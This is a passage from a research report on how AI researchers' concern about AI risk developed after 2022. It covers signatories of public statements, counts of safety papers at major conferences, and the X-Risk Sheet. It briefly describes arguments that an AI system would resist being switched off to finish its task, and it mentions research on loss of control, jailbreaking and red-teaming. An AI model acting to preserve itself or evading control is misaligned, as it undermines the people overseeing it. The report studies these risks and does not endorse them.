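A sizeable group of signatories were already worried about AI risk, so signing did not reflect a change in their attitudes. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had four authors, three of whom signed: Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. So did Katja Grace, who runs ESPAI, Nate Soares, Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith, and Collin Burns, who worked with Gates on the study of safety readings. The easiest of this group to identify are the 30 or so people at safety organisations and their funders. Others worked at universities or companies, including the heads of alignment teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Job titles do not show how many of the remaining AI scientists had been worried for years.

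Roughly a third of the signatories labelled "AI Scientists" worked at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This is useful evidence because ESPAI covers such people poorly. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, so by mid-2023 some of the few people who direct the most expensive research were willing to acknowledge the risk in public. But Anthropic's founders had started the company partly because they were concerned about safety, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written about existential risk long before 2022.

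The signatories were a small fraction of the machine learning community. About 21,800 people published at the six major venues in 2022. If all 310 AI scientists who signed were among them, they would make up 1.4% of the total, and the 160 professors 0.7%. Many more researchers took the risk seriously than signed. In 2023, about 47% of those who answered ESPAI's general extinction question put the chance at 10% or more. If respondents were typical, more than 10,000 of the 21,800 held that view, over thirty times the number of AI scientists who signed. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how common the concern was, and many researchers who didn't sign probably shared it.

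### Who stayed away

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun argues that superintelligent machines would have no built-in wish to preserve themselves. But Russell and Gates had argued to researchers that a system without that wish would still have a reason to preserve itself if being switched off would stop it from finishing its task.

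The press release also pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed. Two people at Meta did sign, the marketing science director and a research scientist. Jeff Dean, who led much of Google's AI research, did not. A missing signature alone proves little, because there is no public record of whom CAIS approached. Dean may have disagreed, avoided public statements in general, or never been invited.

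Other researchers objected openly. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, criticised the attention paid to AI systems acting on their own, especially by people who had invested billions of dollars in the companies building them. She and the philosopher Émile Torres also suggested that the Statement grew out of a group of ideologies popular in Silicon Valley, including effective altruism. Staff at Human Rights Watch argued that scientists should concentrate on known harms. Other critics suspected that companies gained from such a warning, because it advertised their products as extraordinarily powerful and might lead to rules that favoured large firms.

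It is reasonable to suspect commercial motives in a chief executive, who can sign without hurting the business. Such motives explain much less about the professors, most of whom had no company to promote, and they don't explain why Hinton would resign from Google to speak about the danger. The objection about known harms concerns priorities. Hendrycks answered it in the press release, saying that the harms AI already causes need attention and that the world must also confront the threat future systems could pose to human existence. Someone could agree with Gebru about discrimination and still sign, since the Statement does not rank extinction above other harms from AI.

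### What a signature can show

Researchers who signed were willing to let colleagues, employers and journalists connect their names with the word "extinction". According to Hendrycks and Woodside, many people in the machine learning community had rolled their eyes at talk of alignment, so the signatures are some evidence that voicing such concerns had become more socially acceptable. The evidence is stronger for prominent academics than for students or junior staff, who depend more on the goodwill of others and were also less likely to receive a personal invitation.

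The statement does not give a probability of extinction, or specify when the danger might arrive, how AI would cause it or what anyone should do. People might sign whether they put the chance of extinction at 90% or at 1%, since extinction would be so bad even if it is unlikely. Signatories could continue training larger models without contradicting the statement, and many did. ESPAI's extinction questions are more informative about opinion because each respondent had to give a number.

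A signature also doesn't show when the signer became concerned about AI risk. The same people might have signed in 2021 if a well-connected organisation had asked them. In January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research on how to make AI beneficial and avoid its dangers. That letter was milder than the 2023 statement and heavily emphasised AI's promise, but it shows that leading figures publicly supported safety research before the 2022 efforts. No earlier statement used wording close enough to CAIS's to serve as a baseline.

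A comparison with the pause letter shows how much the wording, and what it asked of signatories, mattered. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed the letter soon after it appeared, but the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Microsoft's chief technology and science officers and Google DeepMind's chief executive all signed the Statement. They had probably not all become convinced of the danger in the meantime. Unlike the letter, which asked them to stop training their best models, the Statement did not ask them to do anything in particular.

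### Why people signed the pause letter

Signatures on the Statement came without explanations, but there is some evidence of why people signed the pause letter. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of its first signatories for their reasons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published the letter in March 2023 to call for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry before publication. Less than two months after publication, the letter had more than 50,000 signatures.

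Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The sample was small, and the paper was coursework without peer review. The paper covers only early signatories, many of whom signed after a personal request, so their reasons may differ from those of the tens of thousands who signed later. Misquotation is unlikely, because all the interviewees read and approved the account of their own views.

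Almost none of these signatories expected a pause, and several disliked the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, who studies AI and robotics at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that people sign a document like this if, on balance, they agree with its general sentiment.

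They all believed that companies were moving too fast. Some hoped the letter would help the developers. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought a public call for caution gave companies an excuse to be careful. Others were writing for governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, did not think a thousand signatures would make a difference, but believed that regulators could. Many wanted the public to pay attention, whether or not the pause happened.

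The interviewees' worries were as varied as their hopes for the letter. Most mentioned job losses. Others talked about misinformation, fraud, weapons, emotional dependence on chatbots, the concentration of wealth and power, and the low-paid workers who label training data. James Koppel, a programming researcher, was among the few who worried most about extinction, and argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Struckman and Kupiec reported, without giving an exact number, that a large majority did not expect the kind of apocalypse that parts of the letter describe.

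This order of concerns resembles the one in ESPAI and the UCL survey, where misuse and misinformation came well ahead of loss of control. It is more striking here because these people had signed a letter from an organisation whose main concern was existential risk. Most of this sample did not fear extinction, so the number of signatures should not be read as a count of researchers who did.

The same caution applies to the CAIS Statement, even though its wording leaves much less room for interpretation. At least six of the 26 named signatories who contributed to Struckman and Kupiec's study also appear on CAIS's later list: Barto, Vardi, Rosman, Phillip Isola, Alessandro Saffiotti and Steve Petersen. In April 2023 Vardi told the interviewers that doomsday was not upon us, declined to say whether it was coming, and wanted people to deal with the danger in front of them. He may have become more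 worried before he signed the statement about extinction. But he could also have signed without changing his mind, since someone can think both that preventing extinction should be a global priority and that other dangers are more urgent.

### What signatories say changed their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In interviews at the time, he said he had long expected machines smarter than people to be decades away, but the abilities of large language models had changed his mind. Bengio says that he too changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT was released. He signed the pause letter and the Statement, and has campaigned for AI safety since.

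Bengio's case is especially relevant to the 2022 efforts because he had known a safety advocate, Krueger, for years. Krueger, who later proposed the Statement, trained in deep learning under Bengio and two colleagues from 2013 to 2021 and spent part of 2018 as an intern on DeepMind's safety team. Gates and Arkose tried to create this kind of one-to-one contact in calls of less than an hour. Yet Bengio became a public campaigner only after a product had changed his expectations. Krueger may still have mattered, because someone who already knows the arguments can see sooner what a surprising new model might imply, and Bengio had a colleague to turn to when he started to worry.

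Several of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees also described changes in their own attitudes. Barto said that in the early days of reinforcement learning it was exciting when a system did something unexpected, but that this seemed less attractive once companies were offering such systems to the whole world. He compared AI unfavourably with civil engineering, where nobody tests a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it.

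| Person | Change described | What the person gave as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Came to expect machines smarter than people much sooner | The abilities of large language models |
| Bengio | Began to campaign publicly about the risks | ChatGPT |
| Barto | No longer enjoys surprising behaviour in AI systems | The release of AI from the laboratory to the public |
| Isola, a computer vision researcher at MIT | Became uneasy about open-source release after supporting it all his life | The power of the newest models and how easily anyone can use them |
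| Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive | Began to fear serious job losses after years of working on automation | The newest generative AI systems |

All five credited new models or the way companies were releasing them, and none gave a colleague or a safety advocate as the main cause of their concern. Some of the ideas behind their concern were much older. Barto traced the problem of asking a machine for the wrong thing to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and had discussed it at the end of his own textbook. Chuck Anderson, an ML researcher at Colorado State University, had worried for years about exaggerated claims for AI and too little thought about its possible harms.

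The accounts don't settle where people's views came from, because Struckman and Kupiec did not ask. In their longer questionnaire, they asked how people had heard about the letter, what made them sign and what made them nervous about AI, but not when they had started to worry or whether a talk, a paper or a friend had influenced them. The interviewees were also speaking within weeks of GPT-4's release, when new models were the natural thing to mention. A workshop or conversation from the previous year could have affected them without coming to mind.

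The famous converts also do not represent everyone else who signed. Reporters asked Hinton and Bengio to explain their reversal because it was dramatic and both were well known. Newspapers would not be interested in a researcher who became slightly more worried after a colleague's seminar. A better study would take a random sample of the 310 AI scientists and ask each when their concern began and what prompted it, without suggesting ChatGPT or field-building as an answer.

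### Later letters drew on different groups

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which makes a much stronger demand than the CAIS sentence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online guide, quotes the conditions for lifting the ban, which are "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

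Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too. But the institute wanted a broad public movement, and the signatories ranged from the political strategist Steve Bannon to Prince Harry. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed in 2023, but did not sign this text, which would have prohibited their plans. Most of the extra names came from outside machine learning, so the longer list does not show that concern among ML researchers had grown since 2023.

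The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, were employees of AI companies. They may have seen systems that outsiders have not, and they risk more than a professor does by taking a public position on how fast their own employers should move. Their signatures are therefore stronger evidence of conviction than signatures on the 2023 Statement. They are not evidence of a trend, though, because nobody invited the same group to sign a similar letter in 2022. AI companies have also hired many people who were already worried about AI, so some signatories may have held the same views before they joined.

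Public warnings became more frequent that September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV reported that many of his colleagues and other researchers then expressed similar views. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, possibly within a decade, did not seem unreasonable.

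Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had signed the 2023 Statement, also supported the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had co-written an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, so his concern predated the 2022 efforts. But by 2026 he was warning about how soon the danger might arrive, which the 2023 Statement had left open.

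## Safety papers at the major conferences

Publication records are the closest measure of progress towards Hendrycks's aim of having more than a third of the ML community work on safety, because a conference paper usually takes months of work, while answering a survey or signing a statement takes minutes. Under a narrow definition of AI safety, the share of papers on safety accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from about 1% in 2022 to 8.3% by 2026. Research topics changed much more over these years than the opinions that ESPAI measured. But the size of the change depends heavily on the definition of safety, and by one broad count the share has not grown since 2019.

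### Growth at three leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an online tracker that covers 55,794 papers, has the longest yearly series. It uses a language model to sort every paper accepted at the three conferences, based on title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class is for research on the most advanced systems and on models that pursue the wrong goals.

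| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences themselves were growing quickly, so the number of safety papers would have risen even if researchers' interests had stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2025 it rose from 48 to 744, which is 15.5 times as many. This growth has two parts:

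- growth of the conferences: 12,249 / 4,998 = 2.45;
- growth of safety's share: 6.07% / 0.96% = 6.32;
- both together: 2.45 × 6.32 = 15.5.

If safety's share had stayed at 0.96%, the three conferences would have accepted about 118 safety papers in 2025. The conferences' growth therefore explains only 70 of the 696 additional papers, and safety's larger share explains the other 626. Easier acceptance is unlikely to explain the increase, because the conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of all submissions throughout the period.

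Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found almost the same rise at ten venues. They added AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on AI ethics, and counted 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. They also used a language model, which first picked out 3,172 papers that might be about safety, then dropped those that treated it as a side issue. That left 2,182, and their share of all papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025.

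The two counts are not independent, because they use nearly identical classes and models from the same family, DeepSeek. Silva and Oduro ran a better test by checking samples of papers with Gemma, a model from a different family. After weighting the samples to represent the whole collection, the two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics research. They agreed less often, at 85%, about whether safety or ethics was a paper's central concern, and much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. The exact number of safety papers is therefore uncertain, but classification errors could explain the steep rise only if they had suddenly become much more common in 2024.

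### How the definition changes the answer

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety research, close to the one that leading AI companies use in their safety policies. They count an attack on a language model as safety research but an attack on an image classifier as reliability research. They class methods that protect personal data during training as ethics, but attacks that extract training data from a language model as safety. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason. Jailbreaking, or getting past a model's safeguards, mostly falls under red-teaming, the search for ways to make a model misbehave.

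They gave each paper one main topic, so it is possible to recalculate the total with some topics added or removed.

| What counts as safety | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Only control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |
| Silva and Oduro's definition without interpretability, red-teaming or adversarial robustness | 872 | 1.3% |
| Their definition without interpretability | 1,421 | 2.1% |
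| Their full definition | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| The same, plus fairness | 3,960 | 5.7% |
| The same, plus fairness and privacy | 4,936 | 7.1% |
| The same, plus all AI ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |

The first row covers the topics closest to what the people behind the 2022 efforts feared. Control here means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. In six years the ten venues published only 28 papers mainly about these topics. The tracker found more, 101 papers in the same four categories, partly because it includes 2026, but these were only 4% of its safety papers. Both counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. They therefore show how far safety has entered mainstream ML research but understate the total amount of safety research.

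Counting fairness as safety nearly doubles the total, but it combines two groups of researchers who seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that 83% of collaborations on papers stayed within either safety or ethics. Hendrycks had urged people worried about existential risk to welcome those working on near-term problems. Any such welcome seems to have led to few joint papers, at least with researchers in ethics.

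Roytburg and Miller searched for papers that used at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", or 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to filter out papers that didn't belong. Of 102,329 papers at twelve venues from 2020 to 2025, 6,442 passed both filters. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms and 609 matched terms from both lists. Safety papers therefore made up 2.8% of the total, or 3.4% with the mixed papers included. Both figures are probably too low for the period, because the collection lacks NeurIPS and ICML for 2025, when safety papers were most common.

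These shares are close to the 3.1% that Silva and Oduro found, but the two teams mostly counted different papers. Silva and Oduro looked up how their own first stage had classed 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety. It had classed 27% as safety, 31% as reliability or explainability, 32% as general ML and 10% as ethics.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro say that Roytburg and Miller follow the broad agenda of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which includes the robustness of any model. The rest comes from the method. Keyword searches can include papers that use a safety term in another sense, as some work on "conservative" reinforcement learning does. They also miss safety papers that use none of the listed terms, so a broad definition applied with keywords can give a total no larger than that from a narrow definition applied by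 a model that reads every abstract.

### Broader counts find less growth

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has the broadest yearly count of conference papers. It uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. Six conferences accepted 329 such papers in 2019, 696 in 2022 and 1,521 in 2025. Two of the six, AIES and FAccT, specialise in AI ethics.

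The number of responsible-AI papers grew 4.6-fold from 2019 to 2025, while total papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew 4.5-fold, so nearly all of the growth came from the conferences getting larger. Responsible AI made up about 8% of papers at the general conferences in 2025, a share Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. AAAI's share was less steady and fell from around 13% to 8% in a single year.

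A flat 8% is hard to reconcile with the tracker's rise from 0.3% to 6.1% over the same six years. One explanation is that responsible AI was already well established in 2019, so safety could grow quickly from almost nothing while the other topics lost ground. This can't be the whole explanation, because Silva and Oduro found that ethics' share of papers rose slightly. Safety and ethics together grew from about 5% of papers in 2020 to 12% in 2025.

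Stanford HAI's keywords may also miss some of the newer safety research. Its security and safety category grew by 23% in 2025, from 521 to 641 papers, while the tracker's safety count doubled, from 370 to 744. Both effects probably contribute to the flat share, so it is only weak evidence against a rise in safety research. It is still a reason to think that some of the rise may have come from researchers who were already working on related problems.

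The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a trained classifier to estimate how much of the world's English-language AI research is about safety, not just papers at the major conferences. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, staff first labelled articles by hand and wrote simple rules, mostly keywords, that predicted safety relevance. They then applied the rules to a much larger set of articles and trained the classifier on the results. The definition covers research that helps AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. It includes robustness, explainability and bias but excludes most work on privacy.

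By this definition, researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The yearly number grew by 312%, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research. More recent figures imply a slightly higher share, a little under 3%. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. ETO also improved its data between the two estimates, so the difference may not be real growth.

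Most of the 2022 efforts took place in the United States, but according to ETO, American safety research grew by only 66% between 2019 and 2024, the slowest growth among the ten countries with the most articles. It grew by 365% in China and 1,481% in India. This does not show that the efforts failed, because the United States started from a much higher level and ETO's broad definition of safety research includes a lot of ordinary engineering.

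Hendrycks and Woodside had hoped to reach researchers in China, and Stanford HAI's count also suggests rapid growth there. China's responsible-AI papers rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while those from the United States fell from 788 to 394. These figures may be unreliable, because they imply that American output halved in a year when the total grew by 19%.

### When the growth sped up

Interest in the social side of AI was very low at the leading conferences before the 2020s. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) searched the titles of papers at AAAI, IJCAI, ICML and NeurIPS and found that words related to ethics were far rarer than technical terms. This is only a rough starting point, because a title search misses papers that raise the subject only in the text, and ethics is not the same as safety.

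Safety research, broadly defined, was already growing before the 2022 efforts. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported ETO's finding that the yearly number of safety articles rose 315% between 2017 and 2022, from around 1,800 to over 7,000. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, all AI research more than doubled over the same period, so safety's share of the field roughly doubled at most.

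The tracker's narrower series shows the years after 2022 in more detail. In that series, safety's share of papers grew by about 29% a year between 2020 and 2023. The next table compares the actual shares with what they would have been if that trend had continued.

| Year | Share if the 2020–2023 trend had continued | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 3.3% | 8.3% |

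The sharpest change came in 2024, when the three conferences accepted 370 safety papers, compared with about 175 predicted by the earlier trend. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap this large. Measuring the earlier trend from 2019 gives faster growth, of about 46% a year, but at that rate the share of safety papers would still have reached only 4.8% by 2026. The share grew by 46% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, somewhat faster than in 2020–2023.

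Researchers begin work on a paper well before it is published. ICLR papers are due in about September for a conference the following spring, ICML papers in about January for one in the summer, and NeurIPS papers in May for one in December. If researchers take six months to a year to prepare a submission, they began the 2023 papers between about September 2021 and November 2022, and the 2024 papers between about September 2022 and November 2023.

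The 2023 papers help separate the effect of the 2022 efforts from that of ChatGPT, because researchers started most of them after *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appeared but before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The three conferences accepted 101 safety papers that year, compared with about 74 if the trend from 2020 to 2022 had continued. Chance could produce an excess of 27 with counts this small, so any early effect of the 2022 efforts on conference papers was modest at most. A few of the NeurIPS papers may also have been quick responses to ChatGPT, since some projects take less than six months.

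Researchers began the 2024 papers during a period that included the NeurIPS workshop, the release of ChatGPT, the taught version of Introduction to ML Safety, the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk, so the timing of the increase can't separate the effects of these events. ETO found an especially large increase in safety articles in 2023, a year before the jump at the conferences. The difference may reflect the long wait for conference publication, but ETO's broader definition makes a direct comparison difficult.

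The rise of language models also affects which papers count as safety research. Researchers published more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, and ETO found that the field grew by 886%. A doctoral student might have spent 2021 looking for small changes to images that fool a classifier, and 2024 looking for prompts that fool a chatbot. Although her interests would hardly have changed, Silva and Oduro would class the first project as reliability and the second as safety.

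This reclassification could explain a good part of the increase. In 2020 about 18% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count, or around six papers, were about attacking, defending, constraining or testing models. By 2025 this had risen to 60%, or about 770 papers. Some of the researchers who wrote these papers had probably moved from similar work on older kinds of model.

Interpretability papers grew more slowly but still rose from about 19 to about 417, or from 0.3% to 2.1% of all papers. The rule about attacks does not affect these papers, but a similar rule puts explanations of narrow models in the reliability class, so a move to language models could have raised this figure too. Silva and Oduro count interpretability research on very small models as safety, however, so that move is unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise in interpretability's share, and at least some of the growth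 in safety research was probably real.

### Dedicated tracks and workshops

AAAI also held a Special Track on AI Alignment at its 2025 conference and again in 2026, when the track's papers filled a separate printed volume. AAAI described the track's goal as putting the problems of alignment "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". This is close to what Hendrycks meant by rewarding safety with prestige, since the track gives authors a full AAAI publication and reviewers who expect papers on alignment.

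The track is better evidence about the organisers than about the field. Authors had to choose it when they submitted, which gave researchers with suitable papers a new reason to describe them as alignment. dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), a listing of the conference's papers, lists one in the track on finding interpretable image parts for explainable AI, which Silva and Oduro would probably have placed under reliability. The track was also a small part of a fast-growing conference. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions to its main track in 2026. About 23,000 remained after initial checks, nearly twice the number reviewed a year earlier.

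Workshops are a still weaker measure, because they are easier to start and their organisers can accept any papers they like. *Accepted Papers* (2026), the programme of the AAAI workshop Trustworthy Agentic AI, includes a framework for supervising AI agents while they run, but also a method for extracting information from documents and a method for training agents to use tools, neither of which is obviously about trust. Counting every workshop with "safe" or "trustworthy" in its name would overstate the growth of safety research.

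Papers from the 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop do not appear in the tracker's figures or in Silva and Oduro's, because both cover only the main conferences. If the workshop drew people into safety research, the effect would show up in these figures only when those people published at a main conference. The counts do not identify them, but the control-group comparison that CAIS recommended could.

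### The distance to one third

In 2026 ICLR and ICML together accepted 11,979 papers, of which 999, or about 8%, were safety papers. A third would have been 3,993, about four times as many. Safety's share grew by about two percentage points a year between 2024 and 2026, and at that pace it would take another 12 years to reach a third. If the share instead kept growing by 37% a year, as it did in 2026, it would take between four and five years. Neither figure is a forecast, and conference topics often go out of fashion.

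Hendrycks defined safety more broadly, so these figures understate progress towards his aim. Much of the robustness research he would include is in Silva and Oduro's reliability class, but they do not report the total size of that class. As a rough guide, they found about 1.1 reliability papers for every safety paper when they compared their data with Roytburg and Miller's list. At that ratio, safety and reliability together would make up about 14% of papers in 2025, and adding all of AI ethics would bring the figure to about 20%. The true ratio could be quite different, because Roytburg and Miller selected their papers by keyword. Safety and reliability would reach a third of papers in 2025 only if there were more than four reliability papers for every safety paper.

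The starting point is also higher under the broad definition. Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests that about 15% of conference authors had worked on safety in the broad sense by 2019, when only 0.3% of papers were about safety in the tracker's narrow sense.

His aim also concerns researchers, but all these counts are of papers. If every researcher published three papers a year and at most one was on safety, 8.3% of papers could involve 25% of researchers. If only full-time specialists wrote safety papers, the share of researchers would be about 8.3%. The real figure is probably between the two.

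Many people seem to contribute only briefly. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers, 78% had only one paper there. Some were students who had just started or who soon left research, and other topics may have similar numbers of one-time authors. But the figure is a reason not to count everyone who has written a safety paper as someone who works on safety.

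The share of ESPAI respondents who wanted more safety research than was being done at the time barely changed between 2022 and 2024, while safety's share of papers at the three conferences roughly quadrupled. If respondents noticed this growth, the level of safety research they wanted had probably risen considerably. Otherwise, we can't infer from their answers how much they wanted.

### Who writes safety papers, and why

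Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible connection to the organisations that specialise in AI safety. The tracker's creators searched the papers' author details and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a connection in five of nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 they could check from 2026. They estimate that they missed about 10% of connections to organisations, far too few to change the result. By this measure, safety research has spread beyond a small core group, as Hendrycks wanted.

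This spread does not show that the new authors were worried about catastrophe. Companies need chatbots that follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and language models give researchers many new problems to publish on. Some of this research also makes models more useful, which is another reason to do it. Silva and Oduro found that 37% of safety abstracts described no harm. Only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, although their count excluded general references to catastrophic risk. An author may leave out a worry that reviewers would consider speculative, as Hendrycks and his co-authors deliberately did in 2021, so an abstract that mentions no such worry is not evidence of indifference either.

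The tracker's creators wanted to score each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models did this poorly and that people could disagree about it too. The counts are also a poor measure of quality. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so other researchers pay attention to this work. But citations also depend on how fashionable a topic is, and a widely cited jailbreak paper may do little to make later systems safer.

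One project that tried to judge motive was the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a collection of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. One of its maintainers wrote in a comment that they considered Hendrycks's own papers "very borderline" and would probably leave them out if classifying them again. The maintainer thought the papers were good, but that researchers would have written them even if nobody had been concerned about transformative AI.

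Many of the new safety papers would not meet that standard. But Hendrycks had chosen problems that people could work on without sharing his concern about existential risk, so a strict test of motive would exclude some of the papers his strategy was meant to produce.

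## Whether researchers adopted the practices asked of them

The 2022 efforts also tried to change how researchers judge the risks of their own work, which can stay the same even when they publish on safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) made the most detailed requests. It asked safety researchers to write down how a paper affects existential risk, to check whether a safety method also makes models more capable, and to consider incentives and procedures as well as algorithms. The practice of writing down effects on existential risk seems to have hardly spread beyond Hendrycks's own circle. It is harder to trace how many researchers check for capability gains, but Hendrycks and Mazeika were still asking for this two years later. Many more authors answer questions about their work's effects on society, but only because a conference rule older than these requests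 requires it.

### The risk worksheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire called the X-Risk Sheet ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) for authors to attach to their papers. Seven of its 15 questions require written answers, and the other eight are boxes to tick. Authors explain how their work is meant to reduce existential risk, describe a future in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life, and name a way it might speed up general AI progress or bring existential risks closer. Most of the boxes are for flagging possible weaknesses, such as a method that depends on people being reliable.

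Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers to show how candid the answers should be. One paper trains image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures so that the classifiers learn to resist attacks. On its sheet, they ticked the box for methods that conflict with competitive pressure, because the training is expensive and lowers accuracy on normal pictures. Another paper introduced their own Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. They admitted that the team had made a small contribution to general capabilities by speeding up a standard software library to run its experiments.

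At least six papers from June 2022 to March 2024 answer the sheet's questions. Hendrycks is an author of four of them: *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), *Representation Engineering* (2023), *HarmBench* (2024) and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Neither he nor Mazeika wrote the other two, *The Expertise Problem* (2022) and *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023). Both appeared within four months of the submission deadline for the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop, which offered prizes for discussing existential risk. The prizes may be why these two papers answer the questions.

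Six is a minimum, because authors put the sheets in appendices, where they are easy to miss. But even sixty sheets would equal only 12% of the 519 safety papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2022 to 2024, by the tracker's narrow count, so the sheet clearly did not become a normal part of a safety paper.

Some of the answers were as frank as Hendrycks and Mazeika had hoped. *The Expertise Problem*, which is about training AI systems with human feedback, warns in its sheet that better methods could make systems more capable and help people with less expertise train them for harmful purposes. *HarmBench* introduces a standard way to test attacks on language models. It points out in its sheet that its tools could also make AI systems more reliable, which would encourage companies to let them act with less supervision. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* is much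 vaguer, and says it would speed up AI only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might.

### Safety gains that come with capability gains

The second request was to keep capabilities externalities small. Suppose an image classifier labels 70% of normal pictures correctly and scores 60 out of 100 on a safety test, which measures how well it notices pictures unlike anything in its training. Suppose also that, among existing classifiers, each extra point of accuracy comes with one extra point on the safety test. Two teams then try to improve it, with these invented results:

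| | Accuracy | Safety score | Safety score expected at that accuracy | Gain beyond expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 70% | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| First team's method | 70% | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Second team's method | 78% | 70 | 68 | 2 |

Both teams could report a ten-point gain in safety. But any method that made the classifier as accurate as the second team's did would be expected to gain eight points. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure both safety and general capability so that readers could see this difference. At a minimum, they wanted a method to improve safety more than ordinary progress would, and the second team's method just manages this. They advised more cautious researchers to avoid raising general capability at all, and only the first team's method meets that standard.

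They did not consider capability gains bad in themselves. A more capable model may avoid accidents, but it can also do more damage if people misuse it or lose control of it, so the net effect on safety is uncertain.

The norm affects which problems researchers should choose. A model is truthful if its statements are correct, and honest if they match what it holds to be true. Making a model more truthful usually means making it more accurate, which is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika preferred work on honesty. Hendrycks and Woodside warned that even honesty research could have side effects, because lie detection could reveal knowledge hidden inside a model and help developers get more advanced behaviour out of it.

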